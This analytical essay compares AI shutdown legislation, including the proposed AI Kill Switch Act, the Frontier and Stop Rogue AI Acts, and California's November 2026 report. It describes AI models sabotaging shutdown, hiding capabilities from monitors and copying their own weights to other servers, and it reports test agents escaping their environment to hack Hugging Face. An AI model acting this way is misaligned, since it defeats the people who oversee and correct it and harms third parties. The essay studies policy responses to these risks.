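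A weak legal minimum may do some harm, because companies tend to stop there. A developer that now runs drills every month might find that a yearly check satisfies its lawyers, and a host could refuse a customer's request for more by saying it already complies with federal law. In Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the lawyer Parag Amin compares a required kill switch to a required fire extinguisher. The comparison is a good defence of having a minimum, since few people would argue that extinguisher rules make buildings less safe. But fire codes generally also require regular inspections, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent. The hospital can partly protect itself by putting drills in its contract, because the bill doesn't prevent a company from promising more than the minimum.

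### When the Secretary could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
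- loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The sabotage clause could be useful against an uncooperative host because it applies no matter who interferes. If a host refused a developer's instruction to stop a model, the refusal might be a covered incident. The Secretary could then order the host to stop the model, but only if the host was a covered entity.

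A rise in the triage model's miss rate would almost certainly not meet any of these triggers. A model that misreads scans isn't pursuing a goal of its own, and the clause on deaths would apply only after at least ten patients had died. The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 probably wouldn't meet them either, because people were directing the model. The triggers are closer to the report's capability limits than to its performance limits, and someone has to investigate to know that one has been met.

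That investigation may take longer than the incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press coverage, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. An order issued that day would have been too late to stop the attack, though it could have prevented another. With a 15-day reporting period, the Secretary might not have known about the incident until August.

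The bill may not cover this case. It excludes from covered incidents anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in a test. Lieu could answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. That is the more sensible reading, but a company facing a $20 million daily penalty would contest it. Anadolu Agency describes the proposal as a response to a recent incident of this kind, but the introduced text is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. This may explain why the exclusion fits the attack so badly.

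The bill's supporters have a reasonable reply to the charge that shutdown orders would come too late. A company must have the shutdown capability before anything goes wrong, and it can use it without waiting for an order. The government would then step in mainly when a company was slow or unwilling to act. However, this depends on monitoring to detect the problem, which the bill leaves to the company.

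The clause on loss of control also covers a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. If the model has already copied itself to another company's machines, an order to its developer won't stop that copy. That company may not know it is running the model and probably isn't a covered entity, so the Secretary would have to use some other legal power against it.

### Misuse of the emergency power

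The same official, the Secretary, would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the remedy and hear the first appeal. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the appeal would fail automatically. Loss of control would count as an incident however little harm it caused, and models often do things nobody intended, so an administration could probably find a qualifying incident in the records of an AI company it disliked.

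The bill contains some safeguards. The action must be proportionate to the incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and Congress must receive a report on each order. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Anadolu Agency points out that Homeland Security would not get direct access to the company's servers, so an official could not secretly turn off a model. But non-public information the company submits under the bill is exempt from freedom of information laws, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

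Supporters can also argue that the government already has a cruder version of this power, and that an order with a list of qualifying incidents and a report to Congress would be an improvement on the export directive of June 2026. But the bill adds a new power without limiting the existing one, so an official who couldn't meet the conditions of the AI Kill Switch Act could still use export law.

Requiring a working stop command carries much less of this risk than creating a power to order its use. Congress could require the command, along with proper testing, and leave emergency orders to the courts. But a court may take days to act against a company that refuses.

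### Other proposals in Congress and the UK

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors. The bill would require audits and assessments of AI developers, depending on their revenue and resources, and create an under secretary of commerce to license independent assessors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

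That wording would let the government act on a risk alone, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act allows an emergency order only after a covered incident has occurred. But a power over development may not extend to a finished model that already runs in a host's account. An order to stop further training would not remove a danger that came from such a copy.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for discovering and controlling AI agents, including how organisations track them, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The bill is not a shutdown law, but it addresses a problem the other proposals neglect, which is that hosts need to know an agent is running before they can stop it.

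None of these federal proposals had become law when Newsom presented his own plan in Washington in November. WLRN listed the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act as under consideration in mid-September, and the Stop Rogue AI Act as not yet formally introduced. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. President Trump has dismissed the AI companies' calls for regulation, so he might veto a bill that passed.

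A proposed UK amendment concerns the shutdown of data centres. An order to a data centre applies to the host regardless of who built or controls the model, which avoids most of the problems of definition in the American bills. But one data centre may serve thousands of customers. A hospital's records could go offline because of a dangerous model on another floor, unless the order allowed the operator to stop only the machines involved.

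### California's November 2026 report

After the summer's attacks by AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), such a requirement was part of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In response, the California Government Operations Agency consulted the state's emergency office and four outside experts and produced an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

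The report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their own models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down.

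*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, gives the most detailed account of the plan for cloud providers. Developers would coordinate with cloud providers to prepare containment protocols for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. The developer would be first responsible for containing a fault, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act.

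"Coordination" is weaker than the duty SB 1047 proposed for cluster operators. If a host declined to take part, the developer would be left without a valid protocol. A large developer could move its models to another host, but a small one might have no alternative. The legislature could strengthen the recommendation by requiring hosts to carry out stop requests that follow an approved protocol.

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the plan includes regular tests. Independent technical bodies would check that an advanced model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The tests' value depends on how often they take place. Even if monthly tests never failed, it would take five years to support a claim that the shutdown fails less than once in 20 attempts. Stopping a popular model every month would also disrupt its users, so the testers would probably have to stop it in one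 region at a time, or for a small share of traffic.

The testers' independence matters too. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The report suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that the companies no longer choose their own. California already has part of the necessary law, as Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

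Testers can check whether a model can copy itself, but they can't retrieve a copy that is already outside the developer's control. Al Bayan reports that the proposal acknowledges how hard it is to disable a model already running on independent outside servers. A company that has downloaded open weights would have no reason to take part in the developer's shutdown protocol, and its machines might be in another country.

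The state's emergency power would begin earlier than the federal one because officials could act before an incident. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

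Letting the state order a shutdown earlier makes a mistaken order more likely, and a mistaken order would mostly harm services that depend on the model. Suppose the triage developer had built its product on a frontier model that the state then shut down because of its hacking ability. For patients, this would be a false trip, because all 21 hospital networks would lose their scores on the same evening even if the miss rate had never risen above 1%.

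The report recommends that officials use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. In the hacking example, they could require the developer to block computer code in the model's outputs while leaving hospital services running. This works only if the developer has already built such controls and the host can apply them. Anthropic had no such control in June, when it had to cut off every user.

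To account for dependent services, the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and requires a company that receives an order to notify its users as far as practicable. The hospital might therefore learn about the shutdown only after the scores had stopped. Officials may also be reluctant to stop a model that many hospitals and utilities depend on, even when they should. A tested fallback at each hospital would reduce the damage and make a justified order easier to give.

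California's recommendations have no legal force without legislative approval, so the state can't currently order a shutdown under the proposed framework, according to UA.News. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law. Newsom also presented the plan as a template for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).
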